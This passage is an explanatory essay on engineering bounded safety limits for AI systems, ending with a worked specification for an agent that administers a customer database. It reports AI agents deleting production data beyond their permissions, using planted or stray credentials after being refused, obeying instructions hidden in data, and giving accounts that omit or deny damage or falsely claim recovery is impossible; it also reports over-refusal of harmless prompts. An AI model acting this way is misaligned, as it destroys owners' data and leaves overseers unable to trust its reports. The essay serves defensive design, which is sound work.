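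The correction can be made stronger. On Qwen2, the strongest setting cut the adaptive attack's success from 25 to under 3 per cent, but the model then refused 77 per cent of harmless prompts, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56 to 38 per cent. This is the nuisance problem again, and here a strict limit removes most of the model's usefulness.

Even at the normal setting, Qwen2's maths score was 13 per cent with BarrierSteer and 25 per cent without it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method preserves ability. The correction itself may not be the cause, because the score falls by the same amount with SaP and a simpler steering method, and weakening the correction tenfold hardly changes it.

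### Does the learned boundary match harm?

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected state satisfies the barrier condition for the learned safe set. The proof assumes that the method can push the hidden state in any direction, and it holds only near the current state. They state that the guarantee depends on the barriers capturing the intended property and is not a worst-case guarantee about the text.

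The barriers may not capture it. Each label applies to a whole response, so every token of a harmful answer counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening sentence. The networks may therefore learn what the beginning of a harmful answer looks like, which an attacker can disguise. An automated classifier also judged the final results, so "0.0 per cent" means this classifier found no harm.

The adaptive attack gives the most direct evidence. Where it succeeded, either the boundary was in the wrong place or the correction was too weak to keep the state inside it. The results for stronger corrections suggest that both happen. Most attacks then fail, so the boundary excludes many harmful answers. But most harmless prompts that sound dangerous also fail to get good answers, so the boundary excludes many of those too.

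A second method tries to keep a distance from the boundary. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that an ordinary barrier function lets the state approach the boundary as closely as it likes, which leaves no room for error. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that becomes infinite at a chosen distance from the boundary. If h is the clearance and ε the smallest clearance allowed, one version is

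V = ln(h / (h − ε))

With ε at 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.4 at a clearance of 0.3 to 2.4 at a clearance of 0.11. The controller must reduce the penalty whenever the clearance falls below a target, so the clearance starts to increase again before it reaches 0.1.

The proof covers an idealised language model, in which the layers form a continuous flow and the controller adjusts the first token continuously and with unlimited force. The adjustment affects the toxicity score of the last token only indirectly, much as brakes affect a car's distance from a wall only through its speed. Singh and colleagues say that their guarantees apply to this model and its score, not to the behaviour of a deployed system. The guarantee also lapses wherever the score is locally flat, including at the least toxic states, because small changes there barely affect the score.

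The team tested the method on a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only two tokens and one attention head. "Toxicity" was the angle between the last token and a direction chosen as safe. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. No trial crossed the boundary, but two (1.3 per cent) broke the 0.1 margin that the theorem guarantees. The likely reason, which the team has not confirmed, is that the theorem assumes continuous updates to the control, while a computer updates it at intervals.

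Singh and colleagues also show how a margin can make up for an imperfect boundary. Their controller needs a smooth score, so it may have to use a smooth copy of the real toxicity classifier. If the copy's score is always within 0.04 of the real one, and the controller keeps the copy's score at least 0.1 inside the limit, the real score stays at least 0.06 inside it.

The same argument would settle the question about harm if someone could put a limit on how wrong a toxicity score can be about harm. Nobody can, because harm has no scale to compare the score with. An engineer who sets the reactor's trip knows that the gauge is accurate to 0.2 bar because they tested it against a better gauge. A score computed from hidden states is tested against human judgement, which is slow and sometimes divided. Attackers also look for the cases where the score and human judgement disagree.

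### Tool calls

Some limits apply to tool calls, which are much easier to define. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that sits between an AI agent and the computer it runs on. Before the agent can read a file, run a command or contact a website, the program checks the request against a list of rules and allows it, denies it or asks the user. It also records every decision, so the user can reconstruct what the agent tried to do.

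The default rules let the agent read and write files in its project folder. They block access to passwords and keys, and they block commands that download a program and immediately run it. They require the user's approval before the agent deletes records from a database or installs software with administrator rights.

Aravind tested AgentWall 0.8.1 with a script that sent it 14 tool calls, and 13 got the expected decision. The other was a command to delete a temporary folder, which should have gone to the user for approval. AgentWall blocked it because a rule against deleting the whole disk matched any path that began with the same character. Decisions took 0.2 milliseconds on average and never more than 0.75, so speed is not a reason to avoid limits of this kind.

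The evidence on safety is thin. Aravind wrote the program and chose the test calls, and no agent took part. Even if the 14 calls had been a random sample of the dangerous calls that agents really make, and AgentWall had stopped them all, it could still miss nearly 1 in 5 such calls. By comparison, the reactor's trip needed 149 tests without a failure to support its figure.

The single error shows again why a limit should apply to what a command does rather than to its wording. Here, relying on the wording made the limit too strict, but it can also make a limit too loose. If the rules allow an agent to write a program in its project folder and run it, the program could delete the user's files without the agent ever sending a command that contains the word "delete". To prevent this, the operating system would have to enforce the limit on whatever the program does. Aravind describes AgentWall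 as a complement to operating-system isolation, and doesn't claim that it would stop a sophisticated attacker who already controls the computer.

### Proof, measurement and opponents

| Limit | Proof | Measured result | Opponent in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on machine commands (Du and Chan) | Covers the physical limit, if the model of the machine is right | Simulations and robot demonstrations | None reported |
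| Predicted consequences (Pandya and colleagues) | Covers the exact solution but not the trained guardrail | 77.3% success in driving | None |
| Hidden states (Tran and colleagues) | Covers the learned boundary, near the current state | 0 to 1.3% of ordinary attacks succeed | Adaptive attack, 1.6 to 53% success |
| Hidden states with a margin (Singh and colleagues) | Covers an idealised model | 1.3% of trials break the margin | Disturbances of limited size |
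| Tool calls (Aravind) | None | 13 of 14 decisions as expected | None, since the calls were scripted |

Among these systems, the ones with stronger proofs seem to have less to do with actual harm. The most careful theorem in the table is about an angle on a circle, while ReGuard's monitor predicts actual collisions but has no guarantee. Filters on machine commands come closest to combining proof with relevance to harm, because the quantities engineers can prove something about, such as distance or force, often determine whether a machine injures someone.

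The column of opponents is probably the most useful one for a buyer. BarrierSteer looks worst in it because its developers ran a harder test. With only the ordinary attacks, it would have appeared almost perfect on all four models. The success rates for ReGuard and AgentWall come from that easier kind of test, so ranking them above BarrierSteer would be a mistake until someone has tried to defeat them.

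Tool-call limits have the most room to improve, because their rules are short enough to verify. The proof for the PocketFlow agent framework, described earlier, covered every sequence of four types of action. AgentWall covers many more types of action but has no proof. A product that combined such a proof with AgentWall's wider coverage would be much stronger than either system, though only against harms that someone can describe as a tool call.

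### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme aimed to produce large demonstrations of such limits. In its original 2024 thesis, the programme hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers.

Ammann gives two reasons for revising the plan in May 2026. First, AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have adapted AI models to the work. It moved that part's £18 million into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Second, an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

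ARIA has moved some of its effort from gatekeepers, which would bound what an AI system may do, to verified software, which makes the systems an AI might attack harder to break. This is like moving some of the effort spent on a pressure vessel's trip into strengthening the vessel itself. Verified software helps whoever built the AI and whatever rules its developer follows, so it needs no international agreement, but it protects only the organisations that install it and only against attacks on software.

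The first applications are in cybersecurity, where there is already evidence that formally verified software can withstand skilled attackers. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. None of the limits in the table has a comparable record. The obstacle has been the effort of proving software correct, which has grown steeply with the software's size. Ammann expects AI to reduce that effort.

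Under this plan, AI agents mostly produce the verified software, and the proofs don't cover how those agents would behave elsewhere. The programme's benefit from AI depends partly on the models' reliability, so Ammann lists an open question about whether advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme ends in late 2027. By May 2026 it had allocated all its money for tools but not all its money for applications, and ARIA had not decided whether to hold another funding call for applications in 2027.

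## A worked example: bounding an AI agent that manages a database

A hypothetical company keeps 200,000 customer records in a database and lets an AI agent administer it. The agent merges duplicates, corrects addresses and removes closed accounts. On a normal day it deletes about 40 records. The hazard is permanent loss of records. Staff could rebuild about 10,000 from invoices and emails, so the company sets its tolerable loss at that number.

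### The count and its limits

The variable is the number of records deleted since the last verified backup, meaning a copy that has passed a test restore. It meets the criteria for a variable an engineer can bound, because it can be read from the database immediately and closely tracks the harm. It also errs toward overstating the harm, since the backup would restore most of the deleted records.

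The count must come from the database's own log of changes, not from the agent's report. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents running on small open models database tasks, most with built-in hazards. In at least a fifth of the trials with damage, the agent's account was missing or useless, usually because the agent had reached its step limit before reporting. At least 4 per cent of the accounts that agents did give overlooked or denied the damage. Agents can also be wrong about recovery. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a coding platform, wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told the owner that a rollback was impossible, but a rollback then restored the data.

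A command that drops a whole table may leave only one entry in the log, so the count would rise by one while 200,000 records disappeared. The company therefore does not give the agent's account permission to drop or empty a table, and the agent can delete only individual records.

The company sets the alarm at 100, two and a half times a normal day's deletions. For the trip, suppose that the agent can delete 500 records a second and that the system needs 5 seconds to detect the problem and revoke access. The response-time method used for the reactor gives

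highest trip point = 10,000 − 500 × 5 = 7,500

The invented speed is realistic. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports a developer's claim that a script written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, or about 540 a second. At that speed, a trip at 7,500 would act too late, so the company chooses 6,000, which is low enough for any speed up to 800 records a second.

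If the agent deletes 500 records a second, the count goes from the alarm to the trip in about 12 seconds. A person who needs 10 minutes to respond can prevent the trip only if the agent deletes fewer than about 10 records a second. The alarm is therefore useful against slow mistakes, such as a faulty rule for spotting duplicates.

For a single command that deletes every record as one change, the company needs an interlock, which has no overshoot.

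### The allowance as an invariant

The company sets the interlock's allowance at 5,000 rather than the full 10,000 so that the trip doesn't interrupt work the interlock has permitted. The count can then reach 6,000 only if a deletion has got past the interlock, so every trip is also a sign that the interlock has failed.

Let D be the records deleted since the last verified backup and P the deletions in requests that are still running. The remaining allowance is

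h = 5,000 − D − P

and the interlock permits a request to delete n records only if n ≤ h. A permitted request adds at most h to the total, and a refused one adds nothing. If the total starts at or below 5,000, it stays there whatever the agent asks for and in whatever order. Splitting a large deletion into small ones does not help the agent either.

P matters for the same reason the cancellation fees do in the cloud-computing example. Suppose 1,000 deletions remain and two copies of the agent each ask for 800 at the same moment. A check that ignored P would pass both requests, and the total would reach 5,600. The interlock must handle one request at a time, at least while it updates the total.

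A request such as "delete customers inactive since 2023" does not specify how many records it will remove. The database can run the deletion inside a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. It counts the records that would be deleted, including any linked records, and cancels the transaction if the count exceeds the allowance. It should then return an explicit error. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* points out that a statement whose built-in condition fails may affect no rows and raise no error, so an agent might continue as if its work were done.

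The check belongs in the database because, as *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) argues, that is the last place that can reliably stop a bad write. A filter on the agent's calls is weaker. In Aravind's tests, AgentWall correctly enforced a cap of 30 commands a minute, but a single command can delete any number of records.

Kaya and colleagues' results suggest that permissions and the allowance are both necessary. They configured each database following its vendor's least-privilege advice, which generally stopped the agent from dropping tables but still let it delete rows. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, this barely changed the loss of original records. Between a third and slightly over half of that loss came from deletions that the researchers had requested in an instruction hidden in the data. The allowance would not stop the agent from following such an instruction,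 but it would limit the damage.

### Safe state, reset and bypass

When the trip activates, it revokes the agent's write access, closes its connections and rolls back its open transactions. If the connections stayed open, a command that had already started might still finish. The agent can still read, so it can answer questions about customers, and the company's website keeps working because it uses a separate account.

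*SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that uses a read-only connection, so the database rejects any write the language model produces. The paper calls this strictly more reliable than prompt instructions alone. Removing write permission is safer still, because a program that can send any command can often turn off a connection's read-only setting.

A database administrator resets the trip by hand after finding the cause and checking the latest backup. The reset restores the agent's access but does not set the count back to zero.

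The company will sometimes need to exceed the allowance, for example to delete 40,000 records that it can no longer legally keep. It can do this through a bypass that covers a fixed list of records and expires after four hours. Two people must approve the bypass after a fresh backup has passed its test. The database gives them a count and a sample of the records, and they are not shown the agent's description.

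### What reliability the company can claim

The company can claim that no sequence of requests through the agent's account will delete more than 5,000 records between verified backups. A failure rate would be the wrong claim for the interlock, because its likely failures are mistakes in its code or settings. The evidence would be a proof covering every permitted request, like the one for the PocketFlow agent framework, and it would assume that the database software works. Tests would then look for errors in the settings. Kaya and colleagues have published a library of 22 typical mistakes, including mass deletions and commands disguised to get past a filter. The company could run these on a copy of its database after every change.

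The trip and the backups can fail at random, so repeated tests can put a lower bound on their reliability. Each night a program can restore the backup as a separate copy, delete 6,000 records from that copy and time the trip's response. After 59 nights without a failure, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the trip and the backups each work at least 19 times in 20. After 149 nights without a failure, it can claim at least 49 times in 50. These figures apply only to faults that the test would reveal. The trip on the live database has its own connection to the log, and that connection needs a separate monthly test with dummy records.

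The company cannot multiply the interlock's reliability by the trip's, because both depend on the same database and one bad upgrade could disable both.

No one yet knows how often an agent will attempt a large deletion. Kaya and colleagues found permanent loss in 3 to 17 per cent of trials without extra safeguards, depending on the model, but the tasks contained traps and the models were much smaller than the leading ones. The interlock doesn't depend on the rate of attempts because it checks every request, but the rate matters for any route that avoids the interlock.

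### Overwriting records with false values

The agent could replace every customer's address with a plausible wrong one without deleting anything, and it could do so by accident. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of editing tasks in which the second undid the first, so that a perfect model would end with the original document. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the content, and the errors were silent. The models did better on database files than in most fields, and they mostly rewrote whole documents, so an agent that sends precise commands may do less harm. However, giving four models file tools made their results slightly worse. The AI Incident Database entry on the Replit case also lists fake data among the agent's reported actions.

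As a further bound, the database can copy the old version of a record to a history table before each change and deny the agent permission to alter that table. This closes part of the gap, because an overwritten address can be recovered for as long as the history is kept, say 90 days.

Someone still has to notice a wrong change within the 90 days. The database can reject a postcode in the wrong format, but not a valid postcode that belongs to someone else. Staff can check a random sample of changed records with the customers. If 299 checks find no error, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 changes are wrong. But if the agent falsifies 1 record in 1,000, a sample of that size has only a 26 per cent chance of including a false one. No variable in the database reliably shows whether an address is true, so the company can bound the loss of old values but not the number of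 false ones.

### Spoiling the backup

Even an agent that means no harm may delete a backup, because a spare copy looks unnecessary. In more than half of the trials with losses in Kaya and colleagues' study (215 of 392), the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. One of the tasks told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup.

The company can close this gap by storing backups under a separate account, in storage that nobody can alter for 30 days, and by giving the agent no password or key for that account. The restore test must also check the backup's contents, because a program that only counts the rows in one table would pass a backup whose other tables were empty.

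Even with good backups, an agent could delete many records, because the deletion count restarts after each backup. If it deleted 5,000 records every day, 150,000 would be gone within 30 days. The alarm would sound daily, but neither the interlock nor the trip would act, just as MCAS limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total. The old backups would still hold the records until they began to expire. A second interlock should therefore compare the oldest backup with the live data and block deletion of that backup if more than 10,000 of its records are missing from the live data. Normal work removes about 1,200 records in 30 days, so this interlock would rarely act without cause.

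### Getting a person to delete the records

If the interlock refuses a request, the agent can email an administrator and wrongly say that 60,000 records are duplicates and need deleting. To guard against this, the company can apply the allowance to every account, including those of people and scheduled programs. The administrator would then need the two-person bypass and would see from the database's own sample that the records were not duplicates.

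The remaining risk is that the agent persuades both approvers. Nobody has a measure for this or for other manipulation. Aravind lists careless approval under time pressure among AgentWall's limitations. But the security company Cyera estimated that compulsory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company incidents it studied, according to the Russian news site РИАМО in *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Confirmation does little good if the person relies on the agent's explanation, as one engineer found in February 2026.

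### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with data engineering courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes using Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing what it manages.

1. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Terraform therefore treated the existing equipment as missing and began to create duplicates. He noticed and stopped it.
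2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied an archive containing the old file to his new computer.
3. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the course platform's live equipment. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent announced that it would delete everything through Terraform because this was "cleaner and simpler". He thought the reason logical and let it continue.

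The command deleted the live database, the network around it and the automatic backups. One table held 1,943,200 rows, 194 times the invented company's tolerance. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) also traces the deletion to a set-up mistake on a new laptop.

| Safeguard in the specification | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
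| Count from the log | None, because the log disappeared with the database |
| Trip | None, for the same reason |
| Allowance for deletions | None, because the command went to AWS and not to the database |
| Backup under a separate account | Would have preserved the data and probably shortened the outage |
| Approval based on an independent count | Would probably have stopped the command, if it had covered AWS |

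The specification so far would have saved the data but not prevented the deletion, because every safeguard against deletion was inside what the agent deleted. The company needs another interlock, at the cloud provider, that refuses any request to delete the database. Grigorev turned on this kind of protection afterwards, but notes that a command can turn it off again, so only an account that the agent cannot use must have permission to run that command. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, a stricter limit that sacrifices more of their usefulness.

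An incident two months later shows how an agent might end up using such an account. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that a coding agent working on a test system for his company, PocketOS, found an access token in an unrelated file. He had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete the live database's storage volume, which it did with one call despite written rules against destructive actions. In 24 of Kaya and colleagues' 4,032 trials, an agent similarly used an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in a table, mostly after the database had refused a request.

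The hosting company, Railway, gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion if they made it on the website, but no time if a program made it. In a support thread, *Postgres volume lost*, a customer reported losing a volume this way on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, and an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to programs too and has recovered PocketOS's data, though The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained. A delay is a useful bound because it gives people time to respond without anyone having to judge beforehand whether the deletion is a mistake.

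The delay protects against deletion of the storage, but not against commands that delete data inside the database. When another customer accidentally dropped a database's contents with such a command, Railway's staff replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that these were "two very different scenarios". The company therefore needs a limit and a means of recovery for both kinds of deletion.

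### The one-page specification

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Permanent loss of customer records |
| Tolerable loss | 10,000 records |
| Variable | Records deleted by any account since the last verified backup, from the database's log |
| Alarm | 100, to the administrator on duty |
| Interlock on requests | Refuse any request larger than 5,000 − D − P, with an explicit error |
| Trip | 6,000, complete within 5 seconds |
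| Safe state | Write access revoked, connections closed, open transactions rolled back, reading still allowed |
| Reset | By an administrator, after finding the cause; the count stays as it is |
| Bypass | Two people, a fixed list of records, a fresh verified backup, 4 hours at most |
| Agent's permissions | No dropping or emptying tables, no changes to the interlock or history, no access to other accounts' passwords or tokens |
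| Cloud provider | Deletion protection that the agent cannot turn off, and a 48-hour delay |
| Backups | Nightly, under a separate account, unalterable for 30 days; none expires while more than 10,000 of its records are missing from the live data |
| Overwritten values | Kept in a history table for 90 days, with random checks by staff |
| Tests | Restore and trip nightly on a copy, live trip monthly, library of mistakes after every change |
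| Claim | Interlock proved for all permitted requests; trip and restore at least 49 in 50 after 149 clean nights |
| Not covered | False but plausible values, persuasion of both approvers, theft of data |

### A checklist for other specifications

1. Does it name a harm, an amount that the owner can tolerate, and the person who chose that amount?
2. What measures the variable, and can the AI system change the measurement or destroy the instrument?
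3. Does the limit apply to the running total? If so, what resets the total, and can the system cause a reset?
4. How far can the variable move between the trip point and the safe state, at the fastest speed anyone has measured?
5. Can one action do all the harm? If it can, the check has to come before the action.
6. Does something outside the AI system enforce the limit? *AskDB* (2025) describes a database agent that asks for "double confirmation" before it drops a table, but the agent's own reasoning triggers the question, so a reasoning error could skip it.
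7. Which other routes lead to the same harm, including other accounts, the equipment underneath and people who trust the system's advice?
8. What does the safe state interrupt, and who depends on it?
9. Who can reset or bypass the limit, for how long, and what protects the asset meanwhile?
10. Are there enough tests, on a fair sample of cases, to support the claimed reliability?
11. Who has tried to defeat the limit, how long did they spend, and was their model as capable as the one it now has to hold?
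12. Does the specification list the harms that it leaves out?
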